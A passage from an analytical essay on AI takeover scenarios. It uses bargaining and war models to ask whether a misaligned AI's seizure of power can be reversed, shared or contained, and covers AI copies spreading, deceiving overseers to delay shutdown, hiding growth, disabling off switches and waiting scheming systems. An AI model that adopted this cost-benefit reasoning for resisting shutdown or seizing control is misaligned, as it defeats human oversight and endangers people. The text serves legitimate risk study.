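Delay makes almost every seizure harder to reverse. If the number of copies doubles every three days, there will be about five times as many to remove after one week and about 25 times as many after two. An AI that has stolen money can spend it in the meantime. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The paper also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

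Without a threshold for shutting an AI down, officials have to debate what is happening and whether it is serious enough to justify a shutdown while the AI keeps operating. Finding out who was behind an attack was a key concern in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on rogue AI agents. Colgan and colleagues add that an AI could cause such delays deliberately by deceiving or threatening the people who would order the shutdown.

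Governments and companies have begun to prepare. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Scribner writes that after the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause an agent's activity when its monitoring flags the agent, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

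The rule makes shutdown the default, so the AI no longer benefits when people are undecided. This is reasonable when a false alarm would make a company lose a few hours of work. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic shutdown is generally unsuitable for a country's power supply, because a false alarm there could be a catastrophe. People would therefore usually still have to decide whether to take the most damaging measures, which are the ones they would need if they had failed to act earlier.

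### When a reversal is complete

Retaking the machines and stopping the damage doesn't necessarily complete a reversal. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. A contained AI may survive as dormant copies and become active again when people lift their emergency measures and restore the networks. For example, the message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 came back after a wipe. A reactivated AI might also be harder to stop, because it could have learned from its failed attempt.

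Requiring proof that every copy is gone would set an impossible standard. Nobody can search every hard drive in the world, and a search that finds nothing may have missed a copy. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 copies survived. If those doubled every three days, there would be 10,000 again in about 20 days.

Gruetzemacher writes that keeping some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely would certainly work, and that replacing the network and computing equipment almost certainly would. Both would be enormously expensive, and Gruetzemacher doubts that people would choose them unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival. An indefinite internet shutdown would also be an incomplete victory, since people would still be giving up something important because of the AI.

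A more practical test is whether people could return to normal life without the AI regaining power. They would first have to recover or disable the money, machines and accounts it held, and fix the weaknesses it used. Any surviving copies would also have to be unable to rebuild what the AI had lost. This is closer to how doctors judge measles in a well-vaccinated country, where an occasional case may arrive from abroad without starting an epidemic.

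One way to check whether the reversal is complete is to compare how fast the copies spread with how fast people delete them. If the copies would double every three days when left alone, their number falls only if people find and delete each one, on average, within about 4.3 days of its creation. A country that could do this reliably with its networks running normally might reasonably declare the reversal complete, even if it expected to find more copies.

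The number of copies can be misleading, however. A dormant copy doesn't reproduce, so it wouldn't be counted until it became active, and even a single copy might still be dangerous if it had access to a weapon or a large data centre. People would have to secure weapons and data centres separately, and keep looking for copies long after the count had fallen.

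## The view that humans and misaligned AI could share power

If people can't remove an AI, or won't accept the damage that removing it would cause, they may have to coexist with it. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. The AI might have made so many backups that getting rid of them would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. Or it might control weapons that would make a continuing conflict extremely destructive. People might then confine it to a limited domain, or agree to let it keep part of what it took.

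Defenders of coexistence think humans and misaligned AIs could do better than a grudging truce. Conflict would destroy things both sides want, and either side could lose. An AI with limited power may therefore get more from trade, law and bargaining than from force. It need not care about people, as long as it does better by leaving them in place.

### Trade or force

Bales compares AI systems to nations, which sometimes take what another nation produces and sometimes pay for it. An AI that attacked people could expect them to retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and even weaker systems might narrow the gap in power between people and the attacker. If several AI systems had comparable power, people might also ally with some of them against the attacker.

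How much an AI has to gain or fear from people depends on its abilities. A weak system can't gain power over people. A very strong one could do any job better than people and would have little to fear from their resistance. Bales calls the range between them the "Goldilocks zone", in which an AI could overpower people but still benefits from their work or has reason to fear them. He notes that this range may not exist, because any system able to overpower people might already be too capable to need them.

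An AI in the middle range could still be dangerous. Bales introduces the range to explain when an AI would have reason to dominate people, and he leaves open whether an AI in that range would prefer trade. Slaveholders needed the labour of the people they enslaved and feared their revolts, and they responded to both with force. Trade can also be a form of control. Critics say that the United States has used the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to gain power over other countries, and that China has used its Belt and Road lending programme in the same way. An AI that supplied a country's electricity or medicine could gain similar power without threatening anyone.

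### The range of acceptable deals

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight, given that both sides suffer losses in war. If they could agree beforehand on the division that the war would produce, both would avoid those losses. His model also applies to an AI and humanity.

Suppose they are dividing something worth 1 in total, such as the world's computing power. Let p be the chance that the AI would win a conflict and take all of it. Let a be the cost of the conflict to the AI and h the cost to humans, both as fractions of what is at stake. On average the AI would get p − a from fighting, and humans would get 1 − p − h. The AI prefers a deal if its share is more than p − a, while humans prefer one if the AI's share is less than p + h. Both sides therefore do better with a deal that gives the AI a share x if

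p − a < x < p + h.

If the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning a conflict, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1 and humans' payoff by 0.2, then fighting is worth 0.2 to the AI and 0.5 to humans. Any split that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.5 is better for both. At 0.35, for example, each side is 0.15 better off than if they fought. The range here is 0.3 wide, equal to the total reduction in payoffs from fighting.

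| Situation | p | Cost to the AI | Cost to humans | AI shares that both prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Humans can do the AI more damage | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Fighting costs both sides very little | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| The AI would almost certainly win | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.85 to 1 |

The model shows that acceptable deals exist, but not that they are fair or that the two sides will find one. In the last row, humans would get between nothing and 15%, and they would still prefer that to a war they expected to lose.

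### Why the two sides might fight anyway

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose humans put the AI's chance of winning at 0.3 and the AI puts it at 0.7. The AI will then insist on a share of more than 0.6, and humans will offer less than 0.5. With these costs, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than 0.3.

Humans and a misaligned AI could try to settle a disagreement about their relative strength by sharing what they know. Fearon points out that each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so the other has little reason to believe it. A side may also weaken itself by proving its strength. If an AI demonstrated that it could break into a power grid, engineers would fix the flaw it used. If people showed the AI their exact plan for shutting it down, it could prepare for that.

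The model also assumes that neither side likes gambling, so each would take a certain half over an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon finds this plausible for most state leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. The assumption is less obvious for an AI, which might have a goal that it could achieve only with nearly all of the world's resources. Suppose it values a share x at x², so that half the resources are worth only a quarter as much to it as all of them. It would then need a share of about 0.45 in the starting case, and the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.5. If it values a share at x³, it needs about 0.58, and no such deal exists.

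Some disputes are over things that are hard to divide. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. But he thinks people can usually solve this problem with side payments or by taking turns, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Money and computing power are easy to divide, but control over whether an AI can be switched off is harder, although people and the AI might agree that a shutdown needed a third party's approval.

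Even if both sides find a deal they like, at least one may have a reason to break it later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it is probably the most serious obstacle to sharing power with an AI. A shift in power between the two sides makes the problem worse, but it can arise without one.

### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) propose to get around the commitment problem by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. The proposal covers systems of very roughly human-level ability, which might escape human control but would run a real risk in an open conflict.

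Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system is misaligned has every reason to delete or retrain it, since a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. The system, expecting this, has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with made-up payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
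| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of legal punishment doesn't deter an AI that expects people to delete it anyway, because punishment can't make its situation any worse.

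People could promise never to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent. Salib and Goldstein think the AI would have little reason to believe them, because people would give something up by keeping the promise and gain little in return. The promise may fail even if the AI believes it. Suppose the AI would get 1,000 from fighting, and people could get 3,000 by leaving it alone. If people could exploit an obedient AI for a total gain of 5,000, they could let the AI have 1,500 and keep 3,500, and both would do better. But if the total were 3,999, no division would work, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000.

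A contract not to fight wouldn't work either, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest that the two sides make many small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes, and a court could enforce that agreement in the ordinary way.

In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking a peaceful opponent. The AI then has a selfish reason to leave people alone, and people have one to respect its rights.

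### How much the trade model shows

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But discounting also limits the total value of even an endless series of trades. If an AI values each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's, all its future trades together are worth 20 times the first year's. It would then need at least 84 trades a year for cooperation to be worth more than 5,000, which an AI with thousands of customers could easily make. The limit would be much lower for an AI that expected people to replace it within a few months, so it would need far more trades.

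The model also leaves out anything the AI gains after an attack, while the gains from trade build up indefinitely. An AI that defeated humanity could keep using the captured computers and factories. A fairer comparison is between what the AI could produce with people and what it could produce with everything people had owned. Cooperation is better for the AI only if people contribute enough to make up for the resources they use.

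Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal depends on people having something to sell. Selling resources would be enough only until the AI had bought the ones it wanted, so human labour would have to stay valuable. They argue that it could, even if AI became better than people at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can repair a server in one hour and a person needs ten. If the AI could use that hour for research worth $1,000 to it, it gains by paying the person $400 for the repair.

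But people also need food, energy and land. If the energy that supports the person for those ten hours could power $2,000 worth of research, the AI would do better without the person. Salib and Goldstein recognise this exception, but reply that a very capable AI might end the shortage, for example by developing fusion power. It might, but only if that were easier than taking the energy people were using.

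There is some evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a study in which Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But all of this evidence concerns people dealing with other people, and neither side could replace the other's workers with copies of itself. Bales cites research suggesting that trade with many partners can make war more likely, because a country then depends less on any one of them. An AI with customers worldwide, or with other AI systems to trade with, might lose little by attacking one country.

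Even if trade is worth more than attack, peace isn't guaranteed. An AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking than by waiting. Let V be the value of continued trade to the AI and q its estimate of the chance that people will keep the peace. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, it should cooperate if

q × V > q × 5,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000,

which simplifies to q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000). If V is only 5,001, the AI must be 99.9% sure that people will keep the peace. At 6,000 it must be more than 50% sure, and at 14,000 more than 10%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help here by showing that people intend to cooperate.

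### Making a deal with a suspect system

A company could also make a more limited deal with a single system. If it suspected that one of its models had aims of its own, it might offer the model computing time in return for a frank account of them. As Salib and Goldstein point out, the law now lets an AI's owner break such a promise without penalty, so the model might reasonably expect the company to delete it once it confessed.

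Property rights would make the payment more secure, but the company still couldn't check that the confession was complete. A vaccine is easier to trade because people can test whether it works. Contracts therefore seem better suited to buying an AI's labour than to learning its goals.

### What a lasting arrangement needs

For an arrangement to last, each side must be able to hurt the other, and humans and AI may differ greatly in this ability. Carlsmith notes that AI systems might have no "return address" against which people could retaliate, could keep backups, and would be immune to biological weapons. But people don't need a perfect off switch to threaten an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI much more than it hurt people. In the bargaining model, raising the harm to the AI from 0.1 to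 0.25 lowers the smallest share it would accept from 0.2 to 0.05. The threat would also give the AI a reason to disable the system before doing anything else.

Each side must also be able to see when the other has broken the agreement. Salib and Goldstein would require AI systems to record what they use computing power for, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of their weights. These measures might reveal a secret data centre, but they are less likely to expose an AI that keeps every promise for years while it waits for a better opportunity to break the agreement. The AI would similarly struggle to detect that a company was secretly training its replacement.

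Someone must be able to enforce an agreement to share power. Once an AI owns property, courts can fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein argue that the penalty should depend on how much a violation would have helped the AI become uncontrollable, since the violation may not have harmed anyone yet. But courts can punish an AI only while it remains weaker than the authorities that enforce their rulings. Humanity also isn't a single party, so one government might honour an agreement while another government or a private company ignored it.

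Salib and Goldstein's answer to another objection makes enforcement look harder. They would rather grant AI rights too early than too late, and critics might worry that people could never take them back. Salib and Goldstein reply that if an AI attacked, people would probably unite and override its rights. That is reassuring for people, but the easier it is to withdraw the rights, the less an AI can rely on them. A peaceful AI might fear losing everything because of what another system had done.

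Sharing power also requires that neither side expect to become much stronger, since a side that expects to dictate terms soon has less reason to keep the present ones. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. This condition may be the hardest to meet, because contracts and property are themselves ways for an AI to gain power.

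Carlsmith doubts that a forced compromise would meet these conditions for long. If people are negotiating with an AI they can't remove, he thinks the situation is probably already "quite dire", because the AI has sought power against their wishes and they have failed to stop it. If it has long-term goals, it will want still more power, and its continued presence will give it chances to gain more. His doubts apply less to an AI with short-term or easily satisfied goals, but such a system is also less likely to have seized so much power.

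They also apply less directly to Salib and Goldstein's proposal to offer AIs rights before an AI has seized anything. An AI with a lawful way to get some of what it wants has less reason to become the kind of opponent Carlsmith describes. But the rights would also help an AI that only pretended to accept the arrangement.

### Power-sharing that humans never chose

Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may ultimately be right. Some AI systems might have a just claim to autonomy or political rights. But he wants people to choose deliberately, and with full knowledge of what they are doing, whether to share power, rather than have AI systems force them to.

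People could agree to share power with an AI without freely choosing to. If they give it a third of the world's resources because a war would be worse, their agreement is much like that of someone who hands a robber a wallet. Laws that people adopted before any AI could threaten them would be closer to a free choice, but Salib and Goldstein's main argument for such laws is that refusing them would probably lead to conflict.

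Even a forced settlement would make premise 5 false if it lasted and left people with half the world's power, because humanity would not be totally disempowered. A settlement that collapsed after thirty years, with the AI taking the rest, would only have delayed disempowerment.

A peaceful division could also be so unequal that premise 5 would still be true, for example if people kept the Earth and AI systems took the rest of the galaxy. Bales thinks deterrence could produce that outcome. If people had weapons that were destructive enough and could survive a first strike, even a selfish AI might decide that taking the planet wasn't worth the risk.

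Whether a power-sharing arrangement that humans didn't choose would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much it reduced the value of the futures still open to humanity. Imposing it by force would be a serious wrong, but that alone wouldn't make it an existential catastrophe. If AIs forced people to give up half the world's resources, people might still be able to build a very good future with the other half. People could also lose nearly everything through a bad agreement they signed freely.

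## The reply that limited power would not stay limited

An AI that controls one company today may control far more in ten years, and premise 5 depends on how much power it ends up with. Any of the lesser outcomes could therefore be an early stage of total disempowerment. An AI could use the power it has to get more. If people discover what it is doing, it may have little left to lose by attempting a takeover. People who expect it to grow stronger have a reason to attack while they can still win, and other misaligned systems might take advantage of the resulting disorder.

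### Gains that buy more gains

An AI with money can buy computing power, run more copies of itself, and use those copies to earn or steal more money. Carlsmith also lists ways an AI could weaken its opponents, such as lobbying against monitoring, gaining influence over regulators, backing particular politicians, or spreading mistrust among the people who would have to agree on a response. These gains may matter more than money, because repealing one monitoring law would make things easier for the AI everywhere the law had applied.

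But growth would give an AI more power over other people only if it grew faster than they did. If the trading AI described earlier put a stolen $1 billion into ordinary shares, it would get richer at about the same rate as other shareholders, and its fraction of the world's wealth would hardly change.

If an AI starts with one unit of computing power and doubles it every month, it will have 4,096 units after a year. But stolen resources may bring smaller gains as the AI grows. It would probably take the easiest targets first, bigger thefts attract more attention, and physical experiments take time no matter how many copies of the AI are running. If it gains only the square root of what it has each month, it will have about 43 units after a year.

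Diminishing returns matter most when people are also taking resources back. If people recover 20% of the AI's computing power every month, an AI that would otherwise double its computing power monthly still grows by 80% a month. If its monthly gain is instead the square root of its computing power, growth stops at 25 units, where the AI gains five units a month and loses five. Its power stays limited only as long as people keep recovering resources.

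Power can also compound across many AI systems even if no single system grows. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models a population in which systems spread faster the more resources they keep for themselves. In this model, alignment lasts only while people reliably penalise misaligned systems, for instance by retiring them or taking their business elsewhere. A company that copies its most profitable agent might instead reward a misaligned system, if that agent is profitable because it secretly breaks the rules.

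### An exposed AI has less to lose

An AI caught stealing has less to gain from cooperating, because people are likely to shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns the same reward at every step for as long as it runs, and values each step's reward at, say, 99% of the previous one's. While people control the AI, there is a fixed chance at every step that they will shut it down. It can instead seize control, take a one-time loss, and run undisturbed from then on.

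If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward to the AI. Seizing control is worth 99 steps, minus the reward the AI loses in the process. The AI therefore seizes control unless that loss is more than about 49 steps.

Saklakov assumes that the attempt never fails, but an AI with limited power could hardly count on that. In the table, the attempt can fail, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and the one-off cost is zero.

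| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating, in steps of reward | Chance of success needed for a takeover bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | no chance is high enough |
| 0.1% | 91 | over 92% |
| 1% | 50 | over 51% |
| 10% | 9 | over 9% |
| 50% | 2 | over 2% |

An AI might wait for at least an even chance of success before attempting a takeover if nobody suspected it, but accept a one-in-fifty chance if it expected to be shut down at any moment. Catching an AI in a small theft could therefore provoke it to attempt a takeover.

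An exposed AI can respond by seeking more power only if it learns of its exposure before people shut it down. It would have no chance to respond if a laboratory quietly cut the power, but it might have weeks if the laboratory had to hunt for copies on outside machines. Whether it seeks more power also depends on how far ahead it looks. If it valued the reward at each step half as much as the reward at the step before, it would keep cooperating even if seizing control required no sacrifice and was certain to succeed.

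### Why humans might strike first

Saklakov also considers people who can work out the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, and both sides know this, people will try to shut the AI down before it acts, so the two sides cannot remain at peace. But people may have a reason to attack even an AI that would prefer peace.

Fearon explains this with a declining state and a rising one. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear a future attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue policies in the Balkans that threatened Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise later.

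The bargaining model from the discussion of power-sharing needs a second period to show this. Suppose humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide now and another later. The AI would win a conflict with a chance of 0.1 now and 0.7 later. A conflict costs humans 0.2 and the AI 0.1, and the winner keeps everything from then on. If humans fight now, they can expect

0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

If they keep the peace, the most they can get now is the whole of the first unit. Later, the AI could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it won't accept less than 0.6 of the second unit. That leaves humans with at most

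1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

Humans therefore do better by fighting now. Even 1.4 is optimistic, because it assumes the AI settles for the least it would accept. If the AI could dictate terms, it would leave humans only the 0.1 they could expect from fighting later, for a total of 1.1.

Both sides would prefer some deals to this war. For example, if humans took the first unit and three-quarters of the second, they would get 1.75 and the AI would get 0.25, whereas fighting now is worth only 0.1 to the AI. The AI would willingly promise this today. But when the second period came, it could get at least 0.6, and humans know that, so the deal can fail even if neither side is mistaken or misjudges the other's motives.

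*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general rule for when such deals fail. Peace breaks down if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than fighting now would waste. Here the AI's amount rises by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6, which is more than the 0.3 that a war now would waste.

### How slower growth restores peace

If the AI grows more slowly, it can demand less in the second period, so peace is worth more to humans. Fighting now is worth 1.6 to them in every row of the table.

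| AI's later chance of winning | Smallest later share it would accept | Humans' best total from peace | Better for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no growth) | 0 | 2.0 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | No difference |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Fighting now |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Fighting now |

Peace is therefore possible if the AI's later chance is 0.5 or less. Postponing the same jump isn't enough. If the AI's chance stayed at 0.1 for ten periods and then rose to 0.7, humans would have nine peaceful periods and then face the original choice.

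Peace also requires the AI's growth in power to stay slow. Suppose there are three periods, and the AI's chance of winning a war rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 0.7. Fighting at the start is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to humans. If they wait, the AI could expect 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting in the second period, so peace leaves humans with at most 3 − 0.7 = 2.3. Humans would therefore fight at the start. A rise to 0.4 would have been safe with only two periods, but a third period makes winning worth more without changing the cost of war.

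Powell's long-run version avoids this by assuming that a war destroys a fraction d of everything still at stake. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, and the rising side's chance of winning goes up once and then stays there, the other side fights if the increase is more than d / (1 − d). The more destructive a war would be, the larger the increase needed to make the other side start one. If a war would destroy a fifth of the future's value, the increase must be more than 25 percentage points, and if it would destroy half, no increase is large enough.

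In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that AI is unusually likely to produce large, fast shifts in power. More data and computing power make systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up the development of their successors. He is writing about systems with roughly human-level power.

The historical evidence for preventive war is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and the historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon notes that German leaders hoped in July 1914 that Russia would back down, so fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war but probably didn't cause it alone.

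### What the AI would do while it was growing

A rising AI has good reason to wait, because its position is improving. Monteiro and Debs point out in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that the standard models predict rising states will wait, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the 1930s and 1940s while weak and rising. An AI might also attack early if it expected a preventive strike.

In the two-period case, an early attack would be worth only 0.1 to the AI, the same as waiting for humans to attack. The AI would do better to hide its growth. But if people know that a growing AI would hide, they can't be reassured by seeing no growth, and they might attack an AI that wasn't growing.

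The advantage of a surprise attack could make waiting more dangerous for both sides. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI's chance of winning were 0.5 if it attacked first and 0.1 if humans did. The difference, 0.4, is larger than the two sides' combined losses from a conflict, 0.3, so in a single period no division would keep both from attacking. Fearon doubts that an advantage this large is common among states, and thinks smaller ones mostly make other disputes harder to settle. A large advantage may be more plausible between an AI and humans, if the AI could disable its off switch by acting first and humans could use the switch by acting first.

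A small conflict could also be hard to contain. States often limit wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein calls these focal points, and thinks a war between humans and AI would have few of them. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for AI sparing theirs, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will.

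### Concessions that change the balance of power

People might try to avoid a war by giving the AI a little more of what it wants. Goldstein's examples include letting it improve itself and removing an off switch. Both would make the AI stronger in the next negotiation. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

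But small concessions need not lead to war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each concession strengthens the side that receives it. If a slightly larger concession always changes the chance of winning only slightly, the two sides never fight. The rising side keeps asking for a little more, and the other side is always just willing to agree. War becomes possible again if one concession changes the odds sharply, as giving up a mountain pass or an AI's off switch might.

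The peaceful version isn't necessarily good for humans. If the AI's chance of winning a fight always equaled its share of resources, then in Fearon's model that share would rise by the same small amount each round until humans had nothing left. Premise 5 would be true even though nobody had fought and humans had agreed to every step.

### Other systems that were waiting

Carlsmith suggests that disorder could also lead misaligned systems not involved in the original incident to seek power. It can improve their chances of success, because defenders are busy, and give them less reason to cooperate, because people may be shutting down AI systems of every kind.

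Suppose five AI systems are waiting to act until their chances of success rise above 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% respectively. Each normally has a 3% chance, and every system that acts adds five percentage points to the chances of the rest. An unrelated theft by another AI then raises their chances to 6%. The least cautious system acts, which raises the others' chances to 11%, so the second system acts, and so on until all five have acted. If the second system had needed 12% instead of 10%, only the first would have acted, so a small difference between systems can determine whether an incident spreads.

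A crackdown could break the chain by lowering every system's chance of success, but it could also backfire by making systems willing to act on worse odds. In the table based on Saklakov's model, raising the chance of shutdown from 1% to 10% per step lowers the required chance of success from 51% to 9%. A broad crackdown discourages the waiting systems only if it reduces their actual chance of success by more than it reduces the chance they would accept. Shutdowns aimed at systems that have misbehaved are less likely to backfire this way.

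Nobody knows how many systems would be waiting. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gave a probability of about 25% that a model somewhat more capable than humans, trained with the basic methods of the time, would perform well in training largely as a way to gain power later. Models trained in similar ways might nearly all do this, or almost none, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of models would. He also thought further training might keep changing a model's goals, which would make waiting a poor way to achieve them.

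Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied designs, so that they find it harder to act together. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. Variety probably helps less against opportunism, since each system could recognize on its own that a widespread power failure was a good time to act.

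### What could keep the peace

Alliances can limit a rising power. If another country or an aligned AI would later join the human side, cutting the rising AI's chance of winning a later conflict from 0.7 to 0.45, peace would be worth 1.65 to humans and they would have no reason to strike. But alliances take time to form. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Goldstein quotes, argues that a rapid shift in power makes a military response more likely because it leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach an accommodation.

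The AI might also limit its own power. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength, if this prevents an attack. In the two-period case, an AI that limited its later chance to 0.45 could expect at least 0.35, compared with 0.1 if humans attacked now. The AI would have to prove that the limit was real. A state can hand over a province in public, but an AI that deletes some of its copies may have others that nobody knows about.

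An outside enforcer would solve the problem more directly. If it could hold the AI to a quarter of the second unit, both sides would prefer that deal to fighting. Like the courts in Salib and Goldstein's proposal, the enforcer would have to stay stronger than the AI. Goldstein recommends capping AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. A reliable halt to AI progress would put the case in the "no growth" row of the table, as long as the AI couldn't become stronger in other ways, such as by buying weapons.

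A promise can help even if people only partly believe it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't abuse a decisive advantage from AI. It concludes that this would be hard if the rivals were very confident they were in danger, but that partial reassurance might avert a preventive war if they were unsure. Partial belief can also be enough in the two-period case. If humans believe with probability q that the AI will settle for 0.25 later, and otherwise expect it to take 0.6, peace is worth 1.4 + 0.35q to them, which is more than 1.6 if q is above about 57%.

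An AI that expects developers to replace it may have its own reason to bargain now. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that the stronger later system will share its aims. The 0.6 that the later system could secure is then worth an average of 0.18 to today's AI, so it should prefer a guaranteed 0.25. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists the specification for a jointly trained successor as one thing AI systems might bargain over. It also suggests that tools for inspecting how AI systems work could make their commitments verifiable.

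Such a bargain wouldn't bind the successor, which would still have a 0.7 chance of winning and might have no interest in an agreement another system made. Humans would be safer only if today's AI helped them limit or align the next one. The prospect of replacement could instead lead today's AI to attempt a takeover while it still can.

Even a bargain that both sides keep can become worse for humans as the AI comes to need them less. Suppose AI makes the resources that humans hold four times as productive. In the model from *Human-AI Mutualism*, humans then need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If human labour and institutions need less than a quarter of resources to keep going, trade alone can leave humans that well off only while an AI working without them would produce less than 75% of what it produces with them. Once the AI doesn't need humans at all,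 they can stay that well off only if they are able to destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. Being able to destroy 30 units meets that condition if the AI could produce 100 units, but not if it could produce 1,000.

Matthew Barnett has also argued that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. But such an AI may still want the land and energy that humans use.

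### When to expect escalation or a standstill

| | Escalation is likelier if | A standstill is likelier if |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's resources | Each gain makes the next one larger | Returns diminish and people keep recovering resources |
| Exposure | The AI expects deletion and has time to act | Shutdown comes before the AI knows that people have found it |
| The AI's chance of winning | It will soon rise sharply | It rises little compared with the cost of a war |
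| Surprise | Whoever attacks first will probably win | Both sides could survive a first attack |
| Other misaligned systems | Many would act on a small improvement in their odds | Few are waiting, or people restore order quickly |
| Promises | Nobody can check or enforce them | A stronger outside party can enforce them, or AI progress has halted |

These conditions tend to occur together. Rapid AI progress makes sudden shifts in power more likely and leaves less time to form alliances, restore order or build institutions that could enforce an agreement. Halting AI development would help with most of them at once, but would do little about systems already waiting for a chance to gain power.

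In the two-period case, humans strike while they have a 90% chance of winning, so escalation most likely ends with the AI losing everything. But there is a 10% chance that humans are totally defeated. An AI that would have been content with a small share could therefore still cause permanent human disempowerment, because people could not be sure that it would stay content.

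## The reply that contained episodes could still cause a catastrophe

An AI can help cause a disaster without gaining lasting control. Even if people shut it down within days, a mistake they make in those days could do far more harm than the AI did. The damage it leaves behind, or the laws people pass in response, could as well.

### An attack blamed on a rival state

A government often can't tell at first who is behind a cyberattack, so it might blame another country for something an AI did. RAND studied how American officials might handle such a case in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. It ran the exercise four times over two months in 2025 and reported the results that October. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants. Of the 50 participants in total, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the Principals Committee of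 the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, the participants learned of a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible.

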